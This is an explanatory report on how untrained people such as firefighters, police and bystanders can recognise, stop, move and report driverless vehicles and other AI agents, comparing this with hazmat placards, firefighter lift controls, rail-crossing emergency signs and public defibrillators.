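# How Untrained People Can Safely Deal with AI Agents: Identification, Signals, Stop Procedures and Emergency Contact

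## Who the outsiders are and what they need to know

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in the world or online with little or no step-by-step human direction, such as a driverless taxi or a program that phones a restaurant to book a table. People who own or use an agent chose to deal with it and had some chance to learn how it works. Outsiders are people who encounter an agent without owning it, using it or being trained on it. Many of them, such as police officers, firefighters, pedestrians and people who answer the phone, did not choose to deal with one. Whether they can do so safely depends on what they can find out and do on the spot.

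A firefighter arriving at a burning house might find a driverless taxi blocking the hydrant. If the car had a driver, the firefighter would shout and the driver would move. Without one, the firefighter can't tell just from seeing the car stopped whether it has broken down, is waiting for something, or is about to drive over the hose.

The hydrant is an illustration, but San Francisco fire crews have had to improvise in similar situations. The local news site Mission Local obtained about 15 fire department reports of driverless cars getting in the way, most of them from early 2023. In one, a firefighter shouted twice at a car rolling towards the hoses, banged on its hood and smashed a window before it stopped. By July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, saw a "clear pattern" of such interference, according to its *Trump’s Transportation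 Department to AV Developers*.

The firefighter at the hydrant has five questions, and they are the same ones that anybody has who meets an agent unprepared:

1. What is this, and is it acting on its own right now?
2. What is it doing, and what will it do next?
3. How do I stop it, and will it stay stopped?
4. Who answers for it, and how do I reach them?
5. How do I move it, or undo what it did?

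Responders ask for much the same things. For *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025) interviewed emergency and roadside staff in Texas and, in April 2024, brought responders together with developers and regulators. The responders wanted conspicuous markings with the company's contact details, an indicator showing whether the self-driving system is engaged, and a way to override it. They also complained of long waits to reach anyone by phone. Responders may also need to move the vehicle. In *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, DeLatte (2026) reported from body camera video that after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo taxi that was blocking emergency crews. With software, the fifth question is usually how to undo an action, such as a cancelled appointment,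 a payment or a message sent to the wrong person.

### Bystanders, officials and operators

Outsiders differ in what they may do at a scene. Officials, such as police officers, firefighters, paramedics and dispatchers, have legal authority there, while bystanders have none. Bystanders include a pedestrian next to a delivery robot and a person who gets a message from an automated account.

Officials need different information depending on their job. A firefighter has to know how to keep a driverless car still, how to move it and where its battery is. A dispatcher, who never sees the car, needs its location and a phone number that somebody answers. Police officers also need to know whom to hold responsible. NHTSA pointed out to the companies that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail, but an officer who walks up to an empty car has no one to cite. The Texas Department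 of Transportation's *Texas First Responder Guide for Interactions with Automated Vehicles (AVs)* (2025) covers 19 scenarios, from a routine traffic stop to a passenger who has lost consciousness.

That passenger may not be much help even when awake, and may know no more than the firefighter does about how to make the car back up. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless vehicles in the state. Its January 2026 draft rules, *Express Terms* (2026), define a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle while the self-driving technology is engaged.

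Bystanders want less information and control, and they get less. A cyclist mostly wants to know whether the machine has detected a person nearby and which way it is about to go. Someone in a wheelchair who meets a delivery robot on a narrow pavement needs it to give way. Neither should get into a vehicle and drive it away, and neither is likely to have the right phone number. Texas compiled a sheet of emergency hotlines for the companies on its roads but gives it only to first responders. There is decent reason for this, since a public line would soon fill with minor complaints, such as those about parking. But a bystander, who may have reached the scene first, has only 911 and whatever contact details are painted on the car.

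Some people fall between the two groups. Tow truck drivers and highway assistance patrols physically clear roads but lack a police officer's powers. Some of them told Trefz and colleagues that they had not received the joint training that companies gave to first responders. Training for officials was patchy too. As of spring 2025, neither the Texas standards commission for firefighters nor the one for police had published any requirements on driverless vehicles.

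The operator is the company or person who runs the agent and is responsible for it. A robotaxi's operator is normally the fleet company, which California's rules call the "manufacturer". Outsiders have resented doing the operator's work. In 2023, San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said it was not firefighters' job to "babysit their vehicles" (Hetzner, 2023).

### The driving terms

Most of the evidence about outsiders comes from driverless vehicles, which engineers and regulators describe in their own terms. The standard source for these terms is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by the engineering body SAE International, which defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human drives with varying amounts of help. At level 3, the system drives under limited conditions, but a human must take over when the system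 requests it. A level 4 system also drives only under limited conditions, but it never requires a human to take over within them. Level 5 is the same without the limits. The driverless taxis now on the road are level 4.

For an outsider, the important difference is between levels 3 and 4. A vehicle at level 3 or below has someone in the driver's seat who can hear a shout and has the means to respond, while a vehicle at level 4 or above may have nobody there. According to SAE's chart, a level 4 vehicle may also have no pedals or steering wheel.

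*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, explains that the levels describe features in a vehicle, not the vehicle itself. The same car can be in manual mode, in which a person at the vehicle can drive it, and later drive itself with no change to its bodywork. Someone at the roadside who recognizes the model therefore still can't tell from that alone whether the car is driving itself.

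A level 4 system is designed to work only under certain conditions, called its operational design domain. These can include the area, type of road, weather and time of day. An outsider cannot see these limits. A car can also end up outside them without moving, for example when a fire fills the street with smoke and hoses, or when officers wave traffic through against the signals.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle is supposed to enter a safe stopped state, which driving standards call a minimal risk condition. California DMV describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. This definition doesn't consider what the stopped car may be blocking, so a taxi stopped in front of a fire hydrant could meet it. Much of the friction between these vehicles and emergency crews comes from this gap, because stopping when uncertain is sensible on most streets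 but a poor response in front of a fire engine.

California uses the term "immobilization" for the case that gives officials the most trouble, in which a driverless vehicle stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue unless a person drives or retrieves it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that such stops had become common, but the DMV knew of them only from social media and the news. Companies must now report each one, including how many minutes the vehicle was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

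The last distinction is between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant person gives the vehicle advice or a new goal, for example by approving a route around an obstacle, while the vehicle does its own steering. In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. SAE International (2021) added both terms in that year's revision of its standard and counted this among the more important changes. The person an official reaches by phoning the company usually cannot drive the car away, though the official may assume otherwise. US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies in early 2026 and told the federal regulator that their remote staff generally give guidance or approvals and do not drive (Markey, 2026). If the vehicle's software cannot find a way out even with advice, someone has to come and move the vehicle.

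The same seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff step in. California's filings now give a partial answer for the largest of them, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded 161,824 remote assistance stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every 100 rides. A car that has paused for human advice is therefore a fairly ordinary sight on a Californian street, though a passer-by would have trouble telling it from one that has broken down.

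### Which agents, and how many people meet them

Five kinds of agent matter here, and they put outsiders in rather different positions.

Driverless cars are the most familiar and by far the best documented. Driverless trucks raise the same questions but are much heavier, and California only began accepting applications for driverless permits for vehicles over 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) in April 2026. Delivery robots range from small road vehicles to knee-high machines on the pavement, where nearly everyone who meets them is a bystander. Walking robots, whether on two legs or four, have to balance, so they may fall over when their power goes off. Software agents reach strangers by phone, message or website and have no body to recognize, so the person on the other end may not even realize they are dealing with an AI agent.

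Waymo's figures show the scale most clearly. The company provided 15 million rides in 2025 and operated in 15 US cities in October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In September 2026, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard's account of the state's data.

Ride counts, though, leave out the people a car drives past, who far outnumber its riders on a city street. Mileage is a better guide to how many of them there are. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, and they carried no rider on 47.9% of those miles. So for about 16 million miles, anyone who walked up to one of these cars would have found no one inside to ask.

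The available numbers for software are cruder. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That figure counts people who chose to use an AI assistant, many of whom only ask it questions. It doesn't show how many strangers hear from an agent acting for someone else.

### Why a user manual does not help

Makers of complicated products usually handle safety by writing instructions. This works fairly well for buyers, who have one product, own the booklet and can read it before switching anything on. Outsiders may encounter many different agents, and they have no instructions to read beforehand.

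Outsiders have not read the manual and often would not know which one to read. Six companies held California permits to test vehicles without a driver in June 2026, and each may have its own door handles, lights and phone number. Unlike riders, who accept some terms in an app, pedestrians have not agreed to anything, and even the city may have had no say. Mission Local reported that in 2023 all 11 of San Francisco's supervisors approved a resolution conceding that local government largely lacked the authority to permit or refuse driverless cars. The difference between riders and outsiders also shows in their attitudes. In a University of California, Berkeley survey that the California State Assembly cites, 72.5% of riders trusted the cars, against 51% of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists. Riders chose to get in, so some of that gap probably existed before their first trip.

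Outsiders may also have very little time to work out what to do. Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service, worked with local police and fire staff on a 19-minute training video for emergency crews. The video repeats the instruction to call a phone number. Crews could usefully watch it at the station, but at a fire hydrant they may have only seconds to act, wearing gloves, in the dark and surrounded by noise.

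Officials are a known group, so companies can train them in advance, and better training would certainly help. But nobody can gather bystanders for training, and training gets harder as the number of vehicles grows. Companies already write interaction plans, which tell officials how to recognize, approach, stop and move a particular vehicle. Trefz and colleagues warn that without standard designs and procedures, there could be more variations than responders can keep track of. They suggest a single combined guide, modelled on the one that North American crews use for hazardous materials, which groups substances with shared properties so that there are fewer separate procedures to learn.

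## How placards and a guidebook make chemical hazards readable

The guide that Trefz and colleagues want to copy is the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, a paperback that fire engines and police cars carry throughout North America. The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) publishes it with the transport authorities of Canada and Mexico, and the current edition is from 2024. It is written for the first people to reach a transport accident, who may be police officers with no training in chemistry and no idea what is in the truck. They can use the markings on the vehicle to look up how many metres away people should stay.

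### From a diamond to a distance

A responder can see the placard first. It is a diamond-shaped sign on the outside of the vehicle. According to the Georgia Department of Driver Services, a vehicle that needs placards must have at least four identical ones, on the front, the rear and both sides, so that people can read one from any direction. The number in the bottom corner is the hazard class. There are nine classes, including explosives (1), flammable liquids (3) and corrosives (8). The color and a small picture also show the class. Words such as "corrosive" are optional, except on placards for radioactive materials.

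Tanks and other bulk containers also display a four-digit identification number, either on the placard or on a panel beside it. Most are UN numbers, which a United Nations committee assigns, and they are much more specific than the hazard class. UN 1203 is petrol, regardless of who refined it or who owns the truck. Some numbers cover several related chemicals, so they don't always identify the exact substance.

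The responder looks up the number in the guidebook's yellow pages, which list the numbers in order and give a guide number for each. Someone who knows only the material's name can use the blue pages, which are alphabetical. The two indexes have thousands of entries, but they lead to only about 60 guides, each filling two facing pages. Petrol is in Guide 128, along with diesel, kerosene, turpentine, crude oil and flammable paint. These liquids burn easily and don't mix with water, so the same instructions work for all of them.

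Suppose that a tanker has overturned and petrol is running across the road. A police officer approaches from upwind and uphill, stops well short, and reads 1203 off the panel, with binoculars if there are any in the car. The yellow pages point to Guide 128, which has three distances:

- For any spill or leak, isolate the area for at least 50 meters in all directions.
- For a large spill, consider evacuating people for at least 300 meters downwind.
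- If a tank is on fire, isolate for 800 meters in all directions, and consider evacuating the same area.

The guidebook gives "isolate," "evacuate" and "large spill" fixed meanings. Only responders with the training and equipment to deal with the incident may enter an isolated zone. Evacuating means getting people out of a zone safely, though they can shelter indoors if moving them is too risky. A large spill is anything over 208 liters, or about one drum, so a leaking tanker usually counts as a large spill.

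The rest of Guide 128 is in the same style. It warns that the vapor can travel to a flame and flash back, so responders should remove anything that could ignite it. Crews fighting a tank fire should withdraw immediately if the sound from the safety vents rises or the tank changes color. An officer can follow these instructions without knowing why the sound matters.

Gases that are poisonous to breathe need an extra step because they drift. The indexes highlight these materials in green to direct the reader to a table that lists two distances for each. *Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances*, a technical report on the 2024 figures, defines the first as the radius of a zone that only people directly involved in the response should enter. The second is how far downwind to protect the public, and it depends on the time of day.

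For six common gases, PHMSA also accounts for wind and container size. After a large ammonia spill from a rail tank car, responders should protect people up to 1 kilometer downwind on a windy day and up to 4.1 kilometers on a still night. They can judge the wind without an instrument because the guidebook describes a low wind as one that rustles leaves and a high wind as one that makes umbrellas hard to use.

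### When nobody can identify the load

The guidebook opens with a flowchart of questions, each needing less information than the one before. After checking for explosives, the responder looks for the material's identification number, then its name. If neither is available, the responder can use the class on the placard. Without a placard, the shape of the rail car or trailer may narrow down what it carries. If that doesn't help either, the responder uses Guide 111, "Mixed Load/Unidentified Cargo".

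An officer who could see only the flammable placard on the petrol tanker would use Guide 127. This is strictly the wrong guide, because it covers liquids that mix with water, such as alcohol, and gives different advice on firefighting foam. But its distances are the same as those for petrol, so the mistake matters little in the first few minutes. Once someone reads the number, the responder must switch to the more specific guide.

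| What the responder knows | Guide | Isolate for a spill | Large spill | Isolate if a tank or load is on fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN 1203, petrol | 128 | 50 m | Consider evacuating 300 m downwind | 800 m |
| Flammable liquid placard only | 127 | 50 m | Consider evacuating 300 m downwind | 800 m |
| Nothing | 111 | 100 m | No separate distance | 800 m |
| UN 1978, propane | 115 | 100 m | Consider evacuating 800 m downwind | 1,600 m |
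| Explosives placard, divisions 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 or 1.5 | 112 | 500 m | Consider evacuating 800 m in all directions | 1,600 m |

For a spill, Guide 111 sets twice the isolation distance used for petrol, so a responder who can't identify the cargo closes off four times the area. But the guide doesn't cover the worst case, because if the unidentified tank holds propane and is on fire, its 800 meters is only half the distance in the propane guide. Presumably the publishers had to choose a distance that crews would enforce, since closing a mile in every direction around each unmarked truck fire would empty whole neighborhoods even when the cargo was furniture. When several placards point to different guides, the rule is stricter, and responders start with the most protective one.

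The guidebook also lists whom to call and in what order. Responders notify their own organization first, then call the emergency number on the shipping paper, the document that lists the load. If they don't have the paper, they call a national agency, whose number is inside the back cover. The agency gives advice immediately and contacts the shipper or manufacturer itself if necessary, so responders can get help without knowing which company is responsible. The 2024 edition also has QR codes for reporting incidents and for the Canadian and Mexican agencies, according to PHMSA's *2024 ERG HMEP Grants Conference* (2024).

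One weakness is that a truck's shipping paper is kept in the cab, where it may be unsafe for a responder to go. Normally the driver can bring it out or explain what is on board, and the guidebook lists the knowledge of people at the scene among the ways to identify a load. With a driverless truck, responders would lose the driver as a source.

### The other diamond, on buildings

Buildings in the US often have a different diamond, called NFPA 704 after a National Fire Protection Association standard. According to Firehouse's *NFPA 704 Hazmat Marking System*, work on it began in 1952, about 20 years before the US transport department developed its own markings. Three of the diamond's four fields have a number from 0 (minimal hazard) to 4 (severe hazard): blue for danger to health, red for flammability and yellow for instability, meaning how readily the material explodes or reacts. The white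 field is for special warnings, such as a crossed-out W for materials that react dangerously with water.

*704 Marking System*, from Missouri's State Emergency Management Agency, explains that the ratings help crews decide whether to evacuate an area or start controlling the hazard. For this purpose, severity is more useful than a chemical's name. Without looking anything up, a firefighter who sees a 4 in the blue field knows to stay out.

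The diamond doesn't show which chemical is present, how much of it there is or which room it is in, and it doesn't direct the reader to a page of instructions. Firehouse notes that the standard is binding only where a local jurisdiction adopts it, though some sites display the diamond voluntarily, so a building without one may still contain a lot of solvent.

The two diamonds also use numbers differently. On a truck, the number in the bottom corner gives the type of hazard, so a 3 means a flammable liquid and an 8 is no more dangerous than a 3. On a building, the number in the red field rates how easily something ignites, and a higher number means greater danger. Drums and bottles usually have a third set of markings, the Globally Harmonized System's pictograms, as Fire Engineering's *Understanding NFPA 704 Placarding Is Critical to Life Safety of First Responders* points out. Trained crews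 learn which marking belongs where, but other people can easily confuse similar shapes that have different meanings. Missouri SEMA says the NFPA system is not for the general public.

### What each level of responder may do

The guidebook isn't written for complete novices either. Its first page requires training for first responders who use it, and its guides reserve the suggested operations for people with adequate training and equipment. How much training is adequate depends on the job. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, sorts people who respond to chemical releases into levels, and PHMSA's training guidance (2016) uses OSHA's rule as the minimum for each level.

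The lowest level of training, awareness, is for people likely to discover a release in the course of their work, such as a police officer on patrol. They learn to recognize that hazardous material may be present, keep themselves and others away, secure the area and call for help. They are not expected to do more than that. OSHA sets no minimum hours for this training but requires that people can show they are competent.

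Responders at the operations level, who have at least eight hours of training, protect nearby people and property without trying to stop the release, for example by building a dam downhill of a spill to keep it out of a drain. Technicians, who have at least 24 hours of training, go up to the leaking tank and plug it. Above them are specialists in particular materials and an incident commander who runs the response.

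Under this arrangement, the people who know the least have to do very little. A patrol officer who keeps everyone back and calls for help has done the job properly, even if the tank keeps leaking. This works because someone more qualified is on the way, though they may take a long time to reach a rural area.

Driverless cars have no such agreed division of labor. The deputy constable who moved the empty Waymo in Dallas was doing work closer to a technician's, because securing the area and waiting would have left the road blocked. An awareness level for AI agents would need at least one safe way for a person with almost no training to clear the road.

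### Whether people understand the symbols

A marking is only useful if people understand it, and standards bodies can test whether they do. In the international method, ISO 9186, people see a symbol, are told where it might appear and write down what they think it means. Judges then score the answers. Researchers usually cite a pass mark of 67% correct, from ISO 3864, the international standard for safety signs.

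The American standard, ANSI Z535.3, is stricter. It requires at least 85% of answers to be correct in a sample of at least 50 people, and allows no more than 5% to be "critical confusions". These are wrong answers that could lead someone to do something dangerous, often the opposite of what the designer intended. People who misread a symbol this way would have been safer without it, whereas an ordinary wrong answer leaves them uninformed.

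People can misread warning symbols, such as the one on medicines that can cause birth defects. It shows a pregnant woman inside a circle with a line through it, and it means that women who are or may become pregnant must not take the drug. When Daniel and colleagues asked women about it for *Interpretations of a Teratogen Warning Symbol* (2001), some thought the package contained birth control. A woman who believed this might take the drug to avoid pregnancy and then conceive while taking it.

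Scores also depend heavily on how the tester asks. In *Comprehension of Pictorial Symbols* (1998), Wolff and Wogalter tested 33 symbols with open questions and two kinds of multiple choice. When the wrong options were implausible, scores were an average of 30% higher than with the other methods. Showing people a photograph of where the symbol would appear also helped, both with open questions and with multiple choice that had plausible wrong options. A company could therefore get a failing symbol past either pass mark by making the wrong options implausible. Anyone who claims that the public understands a new light or sign on a robot should have to publish the question along with the score.

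Wogalter, Sojourner and Brelsford found in *Comprehension and Retention of Safety Pictorials* (1997) that brief training improved people's understanding of safety symbols, most of all the ones they had found difficult. That helps firefighters, whose employers can train them, but it doesn't help pedestrians much.

Transport placards partly avoid this problem. Few people can guess what 1203 means, but a responder only needs to copy the four digits correctly and look them up. A bystander with no guidebook can read them over the phone to a dispatcher who has one. Looking up a number takes time, so this method would work better for finding out who runs a stopped vehicle than for telling whether it is about to move.

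### Burned, missing and misleading information

The system's best-known recent failure began on February 3, 2023, when a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous materials derailed and caught fire in East Palestine, Ohio. The placards burned off in the fire, according to Roll Call's *NTSB says bad sensor, poor response worsened East Palestine wreck* (2024). First responders also didn't receive the list of what was in the tank cars, which delayed the response. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the federal government, said the railroad's own people had arrived without the list.

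In letters after the investigation, NTSB (2024) recommended that placards survive fires and stay legible long enough for people to use them with the guidebook. The current US durability rule for placards covers 30 days of open weather, not fire. A status list from NTSB (2025) showed the recommendation still open in February 2025, with only an initial response from PHMSA.

Guide 111 exists for this situation, so the crews should have had instructions even when the placards were unreadable. But investigators found that the initial response did not follow the guidance for tank car fires and unknown materials. Roll Call reports that the board attributed this to Ohio's training for volunteer firefighters, which doesn't cover hazardous materials. The crews had not learned to use the guidebook's default instructions, so a fireproof placard would have solved only part of the problem. This is probably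 the most important lesson of East Palestine for anyone designing a similar system.

Even regular training may not be enough if people rarely use it. Firehouse's *2024 Emergency Response Guidebook* warns that finding the right page in an emergency takes practice, and that most agencies don't deal with hazardous materials regularly. It recommends exercises with chemicals that pass through the community. A free app may speed up the search, but crews still have to remember that the default exists.

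Written information can also be wrong. Three days after the derailment, a contractor deliberately breached tank cars of vinyl chloride and burned their contents, a procedure called a vent and burn. The people in charge had identified the chemical correctly, but the NTSB listed misleading written information about its hazards among the safety issues and found that it had affected the decision.

US rules let trucks carry up to about 1,000 pounds (450 kilograms) of many packaged hazardous materials without a placard, so a truck with no placard may still be dangerous. Guide 111 in the guidebook covers cases where responders suspect hazardous material but see no placard.

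Regulators have since added a second way for responders to get this information. *2023 East Palestine Train Derailment* (U.S. Fire Administration, 2024) describes a 2024 federal rule that requires a railroad to send details of its hazardous cargo to the local 911 center as soon as it knows of an accident. The NTSB had first recommended something like this in 2007. A responding crew can now find out what is in a burning tank car even if all its markings are gone, provided that the railroad sends the right list and the dispatcher passes it on.

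### The design rules behind the system

The placards and the guidebook follow four rules that would be useful for AI agents too, although some transfer better than others.

Hazard placards use a fixed vocabulary. A chemical company can't choose its own color for flammable liquids or its own number for petrol, so what a firefighter learns from one truck applies to the next. The NFPA diamond shows that a vocabulary must also be hard to confuse with similar ones. If one robotaxi company used a blue light for "driving itself" and another used it for "safe to approach", people would be worse off than if neither had a light.

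The second is to give people an action instead of an explanation. An officer can follow "Isolate for 50 meters" at once, without a lesson about vapor. For a driverless car, the equivalent would be an instruction such as where to stand or what to press, since a description of its sensors would not help the firefighter at the hydrant.

The third is a safe default for people who know nothing about the hazard. This is fairly easy to set for chemicals, because keeping away is nearly always sensible and the main drawback is inconvenience. It is harder for a driverless car blocking a fire engine. Keeping away protects the firefighter from being hit but leaves the road blocked, perhaps with people in danger beyond it. Somebody has to decide in advance how long to wait and what to try next, and the answer should be the same for every make of car, since people may not know which make they are looking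 at.

One guidebook covers chemicals from all makers, whereas driverless-car companies' interaction plans cover only their own vehicles, and carmakers' rescue sheets for electric cars are specific to each model. A single guidebook works for chemicals partly because their properties stay the same. Petrol will be as flammable in 2028, when the next edition is due, as it was in 2024, but a software update can change how a driverless car behaves overnight. A shared guide for these vehicles would go out of date quickly unless regulators also kept some features constant, such as how to stop the car and how to tell that it will stay stopped.

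## Emergency controls built for people who have never used them

Firefighters in an unfamiliar building can take control of its lifts in much the same way regardless of who made them. Rail crossings, defibrillators and electric cars also have emergency controls or instructions for first-time users, but they differ in how much they let a stranger do.

### Taking over a lift

A lift normally goes wherever somebody presses a button, which is dangerous in a fire because the doors may open on the burning floor. The main North American lift code, A17.1 from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), therefore requires a two-phase mode called Firefighters' Emergency Operation.

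Phase I takes the lifts out of public use. A smoke detector near the lifts can start it, or a firefighter can turn a key switch in the lobby. Every car then travels nonstop to a set floor, normally the one with the main entrance, opens its doors and stays there. If the detector on that floor has picked up smoke, the cars go to another floor instead. According to Fire Engineering's *Elevators 101*, crews at buildings with automatic recall should find all the cars waiting with their doors open, so they can see immediately that nobody is riding towards the fire. ASME (2007) also requires a lobby switch that changes position only when the user acts deliberately, so a knock from a passing hose shouldn't put the lifts back into service.

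Phase II gives firefighters control of a single car from inside. A firefighter steps in, turns a second key switch to "on" and chooses a floor. The car no longer responds to calls from the landings. When it arrives, the doors stay shut until the firefighter presses the "door open" button. If the firefighter lets go before the doors are fully open, they close again, so a crew that sees smoke through the gap can shut it out by releasing the button. A "hold" setting keeps the car at the floor with its doors open while the crew works nearby.

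Once an elevator is in Phase II, the lobby switch cannot override the controls inside it. The code sets this rule in advance so that the person inside, whom a mistake would endanger, is in charge. A firefighter who climbs into a driverless car to move it would likewise want to know that the company's remote staff cannot override the controls.

The lift controls are for emergency personnel, not bystanders. Stanley's *A Look at A17.4* quotes the 2022 code, which defines emergency personnel as people trained in these operations. The controls need a key, which keeps everyone else out. The 2007 code set a standard key pattern, FEO-K1, and requires buildings to keep copies where firefighters can reach them but the public cannot. One stolen copy works in every building that uses the pattern, but making firefighters search for the right key during a fire would probably be worse.

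The key still isn't the same everywhere. *Firefighter's Elevator Key Switch* (2016), a template procedure for Massachusetts fire departments, covers lifts that use a key numbered 3502. The City of Chicago's *Elevator emergency operations* requires a standardized key under the city's own lift code. States and cities adopt new editions of A17.1 at different times, and lifts last for decades. Fire Engineering's *Operating Elevator Cars During a Building Fire* lists questions for crews to consider, including how old the lifts are and whether the crew knows how to operate them. It advises crews to take the stairs if the fire is on the sixth floor or lower.

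None of this depends on anyone answering a phone, but someone has to keep the equipment working. A test form from the Mississippi Insurance Department quotes the 2000 edition of A17.1, which requires a monthly check of both phases, including a Phase II trip of at least one floor, and a record of the results. Firefighters may not use a particular building's lifts for years, so without these tests they might discover a fault only during a fire.

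The code first covered firefighters' operation in an appendix in 1969. In August 1970, a fire at One New York Plaza, an office tower in Manhattan, killed two people whose lift had stopped at the burning floor. The code committee set up a group on fires the following year and moved the rules into the main code in 1973. The fire may have sped up the rules, but work on them had already begun. Making the controls uniform took much longer. Elevator World's *Elevators for Fire Service Access and Occupant Evacuation* describes successive changes to remove differences between manufacturers, so that firefighters could follow one procedure for any make of lift.

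### Reporting a blocked rail crossing

Bystanders who can't stop a machine themselves can still help if they can quickly reach someone who can. A driver whose truck is stuck on a rail crossing can't stop a train, and a loaded freight train may need a mile or more to stop. In the United States, the driver should get everyone away from the tracks and look for a blue sign with an emergency phone number and a crossing number, which identifies that crossing in a national inventory. The driver can call and give the crossing number without knowing the name of the road or who owns the line.

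The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency Notification Systems for Telephonic Reporting of Unsafe Conditions* (2012) requires the railroad to respond to a report of a blocked track by promptly contacting every train authorized to use the crossing, and then the police. The railroad investigates and has the obstruction removed only after that. This order makes sense because police officers can direct traffic but usually have no way to reach the train crew.

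A person normally has to answer the call. The railroad may use one automated menu, which must transfer the caller to a live operator immediately after the caller makes a choice. It may also hire an outside answering service, which must pass on the report immediately. At crossings where no train may go faster than 20 miles per hour, the railroad can instead use an answering machine and need only check it just before starting operations each day. A driver who got stuck at noon could leave a message that nobody heard until the next morning, though a slow train has a better chance of stopping.

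When several railroads run trains through the same crossing, they must appoint one of them to take all the calls and warn the others, so the caller doesn't have to work out whose train is coming. By contrast, someone reporting a stopped driverless car has to know which company's hotline to call.

Anyone may call the number. A prankster could delay a train but couldn't take control of one, since railroad staff decide how to handle each report. That delay is less serious than the deaths that could result if nobody believed a genuine report. Under the regulations, if a police officer, railroad worker or other official reports faulty crossing signals, the railroad immediately takes the precautions for a malfunction. If a member of the public reports them, it warns its trains and the police, then investigates. Reports of a blocked track get the same response whoever calls.

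The railroad must log every report, including when it arrived, what staff did about it and whether the caller was an official, and keep the record for at least a year. But these duties apply only to reports made through the number on the sign. If the driver calls 911 instead, as many people probably would, the warning depends on the dispatcher knowing which railroad to contact.

Regulations require the emergency notification sign at a railroad crossing to be at least 12 inches wide and 9 inches high, with reflective material and white lettering at least an inch tall on a blue background. Most crossings need one on each approach. A sign on the hut that houses the signal equipment doesn't count, because road users may not notice it there. A railroad that finds a sign missing or unusable has 30 days to fix it, which is rather long for something people need in an emergency. Private crossings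 and footpaths across the tracks need signs too, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *ENS Sign Requirements* (2017).

Some railroads already had phone lines and signs when the Federal Railroad Administration (2012) made the system compulsory, and the deadlines gave them time to replace signs of the wrong size. Congress had ordered the rule in the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which it passed weeks after two trains collided head-on at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. The collision helped the law pass, but it did not involve a blocked crossing. Congress seems to have included the phone system because earlier work on it was ready when lawmakers wanted to act.

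### Letting anyone use a defibrillator

Someone in cardiac arrest may die before an ambulance arrives. An automated external defibrillator (AED) lets whoever is nearby treat the most common cause, a chaotic heart rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. Its electric shock can stop the abnormal rhythm and allow a normal one to return.

The user switches on the defibrillator and follows its recorded instructions. They bare the patient's chest and stick two pads where the drawings show. The device analyzes the heart rhythm while everyone keeps their hands off the patient. If a shock would help, it charges to the correct dose and prompts the user to press a button, according to VUMC News' *Study* (2003). If not, it prompts them to continue CPR. The user doesn't have to interpret the heart rhythm, which requires medical training.

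This analysis is also the main protection against misuse. An emergency stop button works whenever someone presses it, but a defibrillator's shock button does nothing unless the device has found a rhythm that needs a shock. BestBETs' *The Use of Automatic External Defibrillators in Children* summarizes one test on recordings of children's heart rhythms. The device never recommended a shock for a rhythm that didn't need one. It recommended a shock for 96% of recordings of ventricular fibrillation, but for only 71% of recordings of rapid ventricular tachycardia, another dangerous rhythm. All its errors were therefore missed shocks, which are safer than unneeded shocks when the user can't check the result, but can still be fatal.

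In *Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals in the Use of an Automated External Defibrillator*, Gundry, Comess and colleagues (1999) timed 15 children and 22 paramedics and emergency medical technicians in a mock cardiac arrest with a manikin. The children took an average of 90 seconds to deliver a shock, against 67 seconds for the professionals. Everyone put the pads in suitable places and stayed clear of the manikin during the shock. The children had a minute of instruction beforehand, according to Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly*, so they weren't completely untrained.

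The 23-second difference is small compared with the wait for an ambulance. But the children knew it was an exercise, and an adult had given them the device, so the experiment couldn't show whether a frightened stranger would recognize a cardiac arrest, find an AED and be willing to use it.

Some of that evidence comes from *Public Use of Automated External Defibrillators* (2002), by Caffrey, Willoughby and colleagues, which covers a two-year period after Chicago installed AEDs throughout its airport terminals. Of 18 people whose hearts went into ventricular fibrillation, 11 survived the initial emergency. In six of those 11 cases, the rescuers had no training or experience with an AED, although three of them had medical degrees. In four other suspected cardiac arrests, the device correctly gave no shock. Airports are favorable places for public AED use because many people are around and clearly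 marked devices are a short walk away.

A larger randomized trial, *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2004), involved about 19,000 volunteers in places such as shopping centers and apartment buildings. All of them learned CPR, and volunteers at some sites also had AEDs. At the sites with AEDs, 30 of 128 cardiac arrest patients survived (23%), compared with 15 of 107 (14%) at the CPR-only sites. The trial supports putting AEDs in public places, but it doesn't show how well complete novices would do, because these volunteers had training.

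The bigger problem is that people seldom use AEDs at all. *Survival After Application of Automatic External Defibrillators Before Arrival of the Emergency Medical System* (Weisfeldt, Sitlani and colleagues, 2010) examined 13,769 cardiac arrests outside hospitals and found that someone had applied an AED before the ambulance crew arrived in only 2.1% of them. Many arrests happen at home, where there is usually no AED. An easy control does little good if it isn't where people need it. A driverless car has an advantage here, because any control for outsiders would be on the car causing the problem.

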